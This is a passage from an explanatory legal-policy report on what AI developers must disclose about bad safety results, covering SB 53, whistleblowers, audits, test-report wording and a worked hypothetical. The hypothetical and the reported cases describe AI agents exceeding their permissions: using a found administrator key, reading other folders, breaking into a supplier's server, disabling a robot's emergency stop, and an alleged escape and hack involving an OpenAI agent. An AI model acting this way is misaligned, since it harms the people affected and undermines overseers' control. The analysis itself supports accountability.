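But a duty to state facts can fare worse. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a cancer warning that California required for the weedkiller glyphosate. The state argued that the warning was literally true, since one international agency had classed the chemical as a probable cause of cancer, but the court found it misleading because most other regulators disagreed. If a state made developers print a raw jailbreak score on their products, they could object that the number misleads people who don't know how artificial the test was. They would have a weaker objection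 if they could explain the score in their own words. *Zauderer* may also give less support to a duty to disclose facts about an unreleased model, because the developer isn't selling it.

### Employees who report

Employees are often the only people who know that a result exists. According to the bill's official digest, which CalMatters reproduces, SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting, or using rules or contracts to stop them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to recipients including the Attorney General, federal authorities and managers within the company, but not to journalists.

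The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns of a failed safeguard must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. Neither law clearly protects an employee who reports a worrying but lawful event. OpenAI's takeover of the German wiki may have been such an event, unless the company's silence made some other statement misleading.

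A large developer must also have an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. It must update the reporting employee every month on its investigation and brief its officers and directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees. A 2016 federal law also protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking.

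An employee whose tip to the SEC leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. But the tip must concern a breach of securities law, so the employee would have to show that the company misled investors about the bad result, not just that the result was bad. The law that provides these rewards protects people against retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic, have separate protection when they report suspected fraud internally.

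The SEC also forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement, or any other means, to hinder people from reporting to it, and it applies this rule to private companies. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that made no exception for reports to the SEC.

OpenAI whistleblowers relied on that rule in 2024. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise. In July, The Washington Post published a letter in which anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to give up their right to rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected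 employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

The SEC announced no charges in the following year, so the complaint did not establish that OpenAI had broken the law, but it did attract political attention. Senator Charles Grassley, who had pressed OpenAI about the agreements, introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers, and SB 53's limits on contracts became law that September. Anthropic now voluntarily promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This goes further than SB 53, which does not protect public statements.

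### Outside audit

An auditor can look for problems that no employee has reported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including the models it uses internally and how managers make safety decisions. The public could get a redacted report, while directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one.

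The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company, so they depend less on its word. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
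- **Level 3** would take still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

The failures of 2026 suggest that the difference between Level 1 and Level 2 audits matters. A Level 1 audit of a Claude model could easily have missed that Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors, because the fault was in one group of internal platforms, not in the model. A Level 2 audit would have had a better chance of finding it. But even a Level 2 audit might miss an incident that managers had decided to hide.

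Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so they recommend continuous monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents. They also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. To keep auditors independent, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They want a nonprofit body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a market for audits, which is another reason to want that supervision.

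No audit of this kind is compulsory in the United States yet. California's legislature cut an audit requirement from SB 53. Auditors would have checked whether a developer was substantially complying with its own safety protocol and sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Anthropic has promised a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its policy's main procedures, so a developer could pass one like it despite having drawn the wrong conclusion from a bad result.

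## How should safety policies and test reports be worded so that they stay true?

A developer can keep its safety documents accurate by stating facts that its records can prove, giving the date and scope of each fact, and correcting the documents when the facts change. This advice follows from the law on half-truths, unsupported claims and safety frameworks that developers publish but don't follow. It doesn't make a model safer, and a company could follow it perfectly while admitting that it does very little testing.

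### Rules for a safety policy

**A company should describe only its current practice and date the description.** Such a description can still be false when it is published, and SB 53 may bind the company to it. The description should also state its scope. For example, "As of March 1, 2026, an automated monitor reads our agents' actions in coding tests" gives a date and limits the claim to one kind of test. OpenAI's claim that "environments are continuously monitored" is open to dispute because it doesn't specify which environments. The company should also check the page regularly, since readers assume that anything still online is current.

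**A policy should mark intentions as intentions and explain what could change them.** For example, a developer could write, "We plan to hire an outside auditor by June, but will postpone this if no qualified firm can meet our security requirements." Readers then know how firm the plan is and, if it is postponed, can ask whether the stated reason was the real one. Calling something a plan does not protect a company that has already decided to drop it.

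**Opinions should appear with the known facts that count against them.** "We believe the remaining risk is low" can mislead if the company's own experts disagreed. The company could add, "Two of our six reviewers rated the risk as moderate, because we had not tested long conversations." It only needs to include doubts serious enough to change how a reasonable reader would take the opinion.

**A policy should say "always", "strict" or "constant" only if records prove it.** A single gap makes "constant monitoring" false. A company with good logs could instead write that its monitor ran for 99.2% of testing hours from April to June and that the longest gap lasted six hours. "Strict access controls" could become "only 12 employees can copy the model's weights". Replacing "constant" with "robust" or "appropriate" would lower the legal risk, but readers would learn almost nothing from either word.

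**Exceptions should appear next to the promise and name who may grant them.** Anthropic's earlier policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. GovAI notes that the clause was in a footnote, that many readers took the promise to pause as binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, accepts in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Because the test in consumer law is the net impression, an exception in a footnote may not stop a prominent promise from being misleading.

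Stelling and colleagues' revised study of twelve companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was clearer on this point. OpenAI's leaders make all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. That may not reassure readers, but it tells them that the group can't block a release.

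**Developers should announce changes to their safety policies instead of silently replacing the text.** Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks that had become weaker without a clear explanation. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it wrote only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's framework originally named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, but a later version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Some of these changes may have had good reasons, but outsiders had no way to know.

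Anthropic lists the date of every version in its voluntary policy, and it explained the February 2026 rewrite at length. But GovAI found no explanation in the new policy for dropping radiological and nuclear risks. A good change log therefore lists everything the company removed, gives the reasons, and links to the old text. A developer that wants readers to trust its promises should announce a weaker rule before relying on it, even though SB 53 allows 30 days after the change.

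**Developers should review old statements when a new result contradicts them.** To find the affected statements, a developer could keep a list of its public safety claims, with the evidence for each and the employee responsible for it. When a tester finds that a monitor has failed, the employees responsible can look up every claim that depends on it. The developer should post a dated correction on the original page, because someone who reads the old claim may never see a new report.

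Such reviews can also affect how a company behaves. Karnofsky reports that when Anthropic's staff discussed loosening certain safeguards, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in their next public update.

### What readers of a test report need

A score means little without an account of how the testers obtained it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemical and biological weapons, but most of its requirements would suit other safety tests too.

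A test report should identify the exact model version tested and the safeguards that were active. Developers often test early versions, which may be less capable than the one they release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with running its final biological tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. A developer that tested only an earlier version should estimate how much it differs from the released one.

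Readers also need the number of runs, the average score, the uncertainty and the best score. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% over several runs but scores 68.8% in one. The best run can matter more than the average, because one accurate answer about a weapon may be enough to cause harm. Developers should also include failures in the count. They shouldn't count a crashed run as a pass, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

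The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. In the same invented example, the model's score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when the testers give it extra software and more time, and count the best of five attempts. A developer that published only the lower figure would understate what a determined attacker could get from the model. The developer should therefore describe the techniques its testers used, the hours they spent and any attempts they made to get around the safeguards.

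A test's format can hide progress. OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test in which each question had one correct answer to pick. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no more capable in this area. The test's designers later gave both models a harder version that required finding all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that both models may have reached the highest score that the easier version could usefully measure.

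A missing comparison can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models on six chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison was imperfect because the humans had taken a harder version of the test, but readers could still learn much more about the danger from it than from a comparison with older Gemini models.

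The hardest omissions to detect are whole tests left out of the report. A developer might plan ten tests, run seven and publish the five with good results. Researchers call this the file-drawer problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that developers address it and disclose any unreported tests of earlier versions. It also suggests that developers publish a digital fingerprint of their confidential test plan before testing, so that they can later prove what they had planned. An auditor who is shown the plan can then check that it matches the fingerprint and that no planned test is missing from the report.

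Accurate reporting can also stop readers from overestimating a danger. In an update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI said that it had built some tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. A caveat like this belongs next to the score, where a journalist or customer will see it.

Reed and colleagues checked three unusually detailed reports from spring 2025, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the standard. Of the 23 requirements, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and specifying what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The reports came out before the standard, so the comparison shows only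 what was missing at that time. But most improvements would have needed no new science, because a competitor was already making them. If an example or a method is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing it to an independent body and publishing that body's statement about it.

### Why publish results before and after safeguards?

The 2025 proposal by Bowen and colleagues to publish results both with and without safeguards rests on four possible combinations, which call for different decisions:

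| | With safeguards, it refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, it lacks dangerous skills | Probably safe to release, perhaps even for download | May be safe for now, but a more capable successor would need better safeguards |
| Without safeguards, it has dangerous skills | May be safe as a restricted service, if the developer protects it from theft and jailbreaks | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

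Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They estimated the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, then asked them 39 openly dangerous questions. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored just 45% on knowledge. Reporting only knowledge would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, while reporting only refusals would have hidden that o1 knew much more than Gemini.

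The figures only illustrate the argument, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge using questions harmless enough for the ordinary versions to answer. The sample of 39 dangerous questions was also small, and all four models are now obsolete.

Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal rates matter even if a model can't help make a weapon, because they show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. This is their reply to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, such as the model's inability to help. They also accept the objection that a version without safeguards is itself worth stealing, but think companies can manage this risk by tightly restricting access.

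The score without safeguards can also understate the worst case. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two tests, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its skills. A developer should therefore publish both scores, even when it expects one to be higher. If exact scores would help attackers, Bowen and colleagues would let the developer publish only whether the model crossed a danger threshold and give the details to a government body.

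### Four sentences rewritten

The sentences and facts in this table are invented.

| Source | Misleading version | Fact that makes it misleading | Accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | "We constantly monitor our AI agents during testing." | The monitor does not cover hacking tests. | "As of May 1, 2026, an automated monitor covers our coding tests. In April it ran in 1,912 of 1,920 of them. It does not cover hacking tests. We plan to add these by September, but may delay if the monitor raises too many false alarms." |
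| Policy | "We will never release a model above our risk threshold." | The chief executive can approve exceptions and has already done so once. | "We do not intend to release models above our risk threshold, but the chief executive may approve an exception after consulting the safety committee. She did so once, in March 2026." |
| System card | "The model refuses 98% of requests for help with biological weapons." | The figure comes from simple requests. Skilled testers got around the safeguards much more often. | "The released version refused 490 of 500 simple requests. After two testers spent 40 hours developing jailbreaks, it refused 122 of 200. Without safeguards, it answered 171 of those 200 correctly." |
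| System card | "Our tests found no evidence of sabotage." | The developer ran fewer than half of the planned tests, on an older version, and some of them crashed. | "We planned 50 sabotage tests and ran 20, all on a version three weeks older than the released model. Four crashed. We saw no sabotage in the other 16." |

The misleading versions of both system card sentences could be literally true. In the last example, 16 clean tests are weak evidence, because a model that committed sabotage in one test out of ten would still have about a 19% chance (0.9^16) of passing all 16, assuming the tests were independent. The accurate version lets readers do that calculation.

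### Does liability encourage vagueness?

The accurate sentences give a regulator many more facts to check, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to delete them. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary, made a similar objection to the law. One argued that because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, companies would be safest avoiding the subject in interviews and blog posts, especially when their honest view differs from the prevailing one.

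Another commenter, tlevin, replied that companies can't avoid the subject completely, because SB 53 makes them publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The critic answered that these requirements don't cover podcasts or blog posts, so companies still have an incentive to stay silent there. The law therefore requires companies to disclose a minimum of information but may discourage employees from volunteering more.

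Karnofsky describes a related problem with promises that a company makes to itself. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the abilities that would have triggered a pause under Anthropic's old policy, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He argues that it is easier to report risks honestly when a bad finding doesn't trigger an excessive penalty. Karnofsky was defending a change he had led, but his account of the pressure is valuable because it reflects poorly on his own company's old system. Fines could create the same pressure.

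It is less clear how much of the existing vagueness is due to liability. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. They may have expected the law, but they also had commercial reasons to want flexibility. The evidence since then fits the objection better, because OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their more ambitious promises in documents separate from their SB 53 frameworks.

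One option for lawmakers is a good-faith exception like SB 53's, which should reassure a company whose honest risk estimate turns out to be wrong. But the exception covers statements, not failures to follow a framework, so it wouldn't excuse a missed testing deadline. It therefore encourages companies to speak about risks more than it encourages them to make precise promises.

A safe harbour for candid reports could cover that gap. In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine when a developer promptly discloses and corrects a minor breach of its own framework. It should exclude deliberate deception and leave victims free to sue, so that companies can't use a confession to escape the consequences of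 serious harm.

Setting minimum contents by law would address vagueness most directly, because a company couldn't lower its risk by leaving out what every competitor must include. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require a safety framework and a system card for each major model. It wants flexible standards because testing methods change quickly. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to basic facts such as the version tested, the number of runs, the active safeguards and any planned tests that the developer didn't run. Lawmakers could require these facts without choosing the tests.

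Companies might still report the required facts inaccurately. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help if auditors compare the published figures with the original test logs.

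## A bad result arrives: who must be told, and by when?

Suppose a company called Northmere sells AI coding agents and has shares listed in New York. It is a large frontier developer under SB 53, operates in California and New York, and has signed the European Code. On Monday, January 11, 2027, a tester finds that an agent running on an unreleased model acted outside its permitted limits in 6 of 400 test runs. Northmere plans to release the model in February, and it states on its website that its testing takes place "under constant oversight".

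On these facts, Northmere must correct its website at once but has no incident to report to any government. Small changes to the facts would alter that. Each answer below has one of three labels. "Settled" means the text of a rule or a binding ruling answers the question. "Probable" means one side has the better argument but no court has confirmed it. "Open" means either side could win. The answers assume the law as of December 2026. That law may soon change in California, which proposed broader AI safety legislation on November 18, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

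### Preserve the record

Northmere should stop the test and turn off any automatic deletion of its records. Someone has to check that the test has stopped. California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on September 20, 2026, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

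The company should then copy the transcripts of all 400 runs, because it can't prove the failure rate from the six bad ones alone. It should also save the exact model version, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the monitor's logs. Under the Code, it must keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after release (settled for a company relying on the Code). In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, even if the investigation has not begun (settled).

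### Establish what is known

By Monday evening, staff have read the six transcripts. The agent was supposed to work in one folder on a sealed test machine. In five runs it read files in a neighbouring folder, and in the sixth it used an administrator's key it had found. It hid none of this and never got beyond the machine. The staff also discover that the automated monitor was off during 90 of the 400 runs and nobody was watching in its place.

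The failure rate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%. If the agent behaved the same way for customers, a million tasks would produce about 15,000 breaches, though 7,000 to 32,000 would fit the data. The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between the test and customers' real work, which could matter more.

Northmere should record when each employee learned each fact. SB 53 does not define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to define such terms themselves. It is unclear whether a court would accept a company's definition, so it is safest to count the deadline from when the tester recognised the breach. A company that counts from a committee's later confirmation may miss the deadline.

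### Correct the website

The sentence on the website is false because 90 runs were unwatched, not because of the six breaches. An agent can misbehave even while somebody is overseeing it. Northmere should remove the sentence that day and could replace it with "In our January 2027 agent tests, an automated monitor ran in 310 of 400 runs."

Under California's consumer law, a company can be liable for a misleading claim even if it made the claim honestly (settled). A court would likely treat this sentence as a claim to customers, since it states a fact about how Northmere operates (probable). California's case against OpenAI concerns a similar assurance of constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

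SB 53's own ban on misleading statements applies only if the sentence is about catastrophic risk or Northmere's safety framework, and it is unclear whether such a general claim qualifies. If the ban does apply, Northmere can't use the good-faith exception to justify leaving the sentence up once it knows about the gap. New York has a similar ban, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that the state can penalise only misleading statements about a developer's framework, not those about catastrophic risk in general.

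Deleting the sentence may not be enough to meet Northmere's duty to investors. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the Seventh Circuit described a company's duty to correct a past statement within a reasonable time if the company believed the statement when making it but later found that it had been untrue. If the sentence was material and Northmere used it in a presentation to investors, the company should probably announce the correction.

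### Check each reporting duty

| Who must be told | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Northmere's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office | 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | No report due (settled) |
| New York's financial services department | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | No report due (settled) |
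| A suitable authority, in either state | 24 hours | Discovery that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No report due (settled) |
| Both states, in confidence | Every three months, or another permitted schedule | The scheduled date, if the company has assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | Include the result if it formed part of such an assessment (probable) |
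| The public, in both states | By release | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Summary of risk assessments due (settled); whether it must give the 6-in-400 figure is open |
| The public, in both states | 30 days | A material change to the safety framework | Due only if Northmere changes its framework (settled) |
| EU AI Office, incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved, or probably involved, in a serious incident | No report due (settled) |
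| EU AI Office, model report | By release | Placing the model on the EU market | Include the result (probable) |
| EU AI Office, update on a model already on sale | A reasonable time to finish it, then five business days from approval | Awareness that the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker | Depends on whether the older model is similar (open) |
| Investors, annual report | Usually 60 days for a large company | End of the financial year | Mention the result if leaving it out would make a risk warning misleading (probable) |
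| Investors, cybersecurity report | Four business days | The company's decision that an incident affecting its own systems is material | No report due (probable) |
| Customers and the public, false claim | No fixed period; act at once | Learning that the claim is false | Correct the website now (settled) |
| People in danger | No fixed period; act promptly | When the company knows, or should know, of the danger | Nobody to warn yet (probable) |

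Northmere has no state incident to report because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived nobody. For the European model report, Samwald and colleagues require the failure rate and any individual transcript that materially helps to explain a serious risk. The transcript of the run with the administrator's key probably qualifies.

If Northmere's framework under SB 53 promises continuous monitoring of tests, the unwatched runs broke that promise and California can seek a penalty (settled). SB 53 does not require a developer to report its own breach (settled). But under the Code, Northmere must reassess its framework if it has reason to believe that the gap in monitoring materially undermined its compliance. It must also correct the framework if the description of its monitoring is wrong.

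### Decide on publication

No law requires Northmere to publish the result in January (settled). It should first run the same test on the agent it already sells. If that agent also oversteps its limits, customers are exposed now, and Northmere should warn them without waiting for the February release (probable). If the problem is limited to the unreleased model, outsiders could do little with the news before the release, and the system card is a sensible place to disclose it.

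The card should give the 6 breaches in 400 runs, the interval, what the agent did and the number of unwatched runs. A card that praised the agent's conduct in other tests but omitted this one would probably be a half-truth.

A company might not be able to keep a bad result quiet for long. The Code generally requires signatories to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their models after release. A signatory's disclosure policy normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

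Northmere should count breaches the same way for the public and for regulators. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators about more than 80. A developer may have good reasons for such a difference, but it will have to explain them.

If Northmere retrains the model to fix the problem, it may have to delay the release. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, so new tests could take most of a month.

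### If the agent reached another company's server

Now suppose that in the sixth run the agent used the key to enter a supplier's server and read customer records. Northmere should tell the supplier on Monday, even before it understands how the agent got out. Injury law probably requires this, though a court might not award damages if the supplier lost only money. The supplier may have its own legal deadlines for reporting stolen personal data, and it can't work to meet them until it knows about the theft.

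The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so a report to the AI Office would be due by Saturday, January 16. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model, or whether reading records is serious enough to count. Northmere should file anyway, because the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing and a late report would be harder to defend.

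California probably would not require an incident report. The state said that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A court could disagree, but a developer has little reason to expect a stricter reading for a smaller break-in. New York uses the same definition, so it probably would not require a report either. If the agent had altered its logs to hide the intrusion from Northmere, it would be unclear whether either state required a report.

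This is a weakness in the state laws, because governments can learn a lot from a break-in that injures nobody. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

If the break-in is material, Northmere's next annual report should also admit it instead of warning that such a thing "could" happen (probable).

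### If someone could be physically hurt

Suppose instead that the test machine controlled a robot arm in Northmere's laboratory, and in one run the agent turned off the arm's emergency stop. Nobody was hurt, but people work beside the arm. Northmere must immediately shut down the arm and warn them, because the duty to protect people from a known physical danger is clearest here (settled).

The 24-hour state deadlines would still not apply, because a loss of control that hurts nobody is not a critical safety incident (settled). Under the Code, the episode would be a near miss, which has no fixed reporting deadline.

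If the arm had broken a worker's finger, Northmere would probably have to report to California by January 26 and to New York by January 14, assuming it learned of the injury on January 11. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "bodily injury" for this kind of incident but does not require the injury to be serious. The remaining doubt is whether turning off a safety device counts as a "loss of control", which neither statute defines. If the agent were still running the arm and could seriously injure someone else, the 24-hour deadline would probably apply too.

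Older workplace law could require a faster report. California employers must report a serious injury at work immediately, and no later than eight hours after they learn of it (settled). An amputation would count as serious, but a broken finger usually would not.

### If the company sells shares next week

If Northmere plans to sell new shares to the public on Wednesday, January 20, it has nine days to decide whether the result is material, because under Section 11 an honest mistake in the prospectus would be no defence (settled). It is an open question whether the six breaches are material. The result probably would not be material if the fix took two days, but it probably would be if fixing the agent meant a three-month delay to a product that brings in a fifth of yearly revenue, because Northmere could then lose about 5% of the year's revenue.

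Northmere could disclose the result or postpone the sale. It should postpone if it can't tell by January 20 how serious the problem is, since a short delay will usually cost less than a lawsuit over the whole offering. It must also remove "constant oversight" from the prospectus if the phrase appears there. Executives who know about the result should not sell their own shares until the company has disclosed it or established that it is immaterial.

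### If the test was built to provoke the behaviour

Suppose the testers had deliberately left the administrator's key where the agent would find it and made the task almost impossible without it. The 1.5% would then no longer estimate how often the agent would overstep in ordinary work, so Northmere should explain the test's purpose next to the figure. The result would also be less likely to be material to investors.

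The state incident deadlines still would not apply, because the original facts didn't trigger them either. The exception for provoked behaviour matters only if the agent also deceived Northmere. Even then, it is an open question whether the exception would apply, because it covers a test designed to elicit deception, and Northmere designed this one to tempt the agent into using a key.

The Code has no such exception for evaluation results, so the result probably still belongs in the European model report. The website sentence is still false, because Northmere promised constant oversight of its testing and these were tests.

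### If 400 more runs show no failure

A clean repeat would be good news, but it would not cancel the first result. Together, the two sets would have 6 failures in 800 runs, a rate of 0.75%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.6%. Even the second set alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 0.9%.

Northmere also shouldn't assume that the first six failures were bad luck. If the failures fell at random among the 800 runs, the chance that all six would land in the first 400 is only about 1.5%. Something may have changed between the two sets, such as the model version or the agent's permissions, or the agent may have recognised the second test as a test. Northmere should look for the difference before averaging the results.

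The model report should include both sets of runs, and publishing only the clean set would be a half-truth (probable). The repeat could make the result less important to investors, but it would not make the old website sentence true. If Northmere had already filed an incident report in another version of this case, it could amend the report to add the new runs, but the incident would still have happened.
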